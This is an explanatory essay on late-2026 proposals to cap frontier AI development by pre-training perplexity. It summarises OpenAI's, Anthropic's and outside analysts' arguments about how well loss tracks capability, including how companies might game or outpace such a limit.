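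In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a different kind of measure, arguing that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1/2, and the word after that a probability of 1/8. Its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4, so it predicted as well as someone choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

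Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, built on this eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

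Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss measures a model after its first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is concerned that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own problems in making models behave as intended. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods.

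The history of mathematics by language models shows that ability can improve greatly with little change in loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which perplexity differs little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. In that time o1 scored about 95% on MATH, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% of FrontierMath's hardest tier. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would hardly have slowed this progress. In an example from Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general capability scale and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Perplexity started improving again with GPT-5.3, before the famous proofs of 2026, so it does seem to reflect part of what matters.

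In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the progress that perplexity misses. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. Ivanov calls it far from certain that this also holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

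Companies might also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite if the test contains a Z, though the model may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover share the worry about better training methods, and add that companies that had saved up such methods could advance very quickly once a limit ended. They still think a limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would gain time and people could improve the rules.

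That seems a fair judgement of perplexity as one measure among several. Kaplan works for a competitor, but Pachocki had himself acknowledged that the measure ignores advances outside this first stage of training and isn't tied to tests that people could act on. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so a regulator can't tell from perplexity alone when a model becomes dangerous. Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't specify in their post where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. If companies agree on those details before a model reaches the limit, outsiders will be able to tell whether a later change was made because safeguards improved or just to let a new model through.
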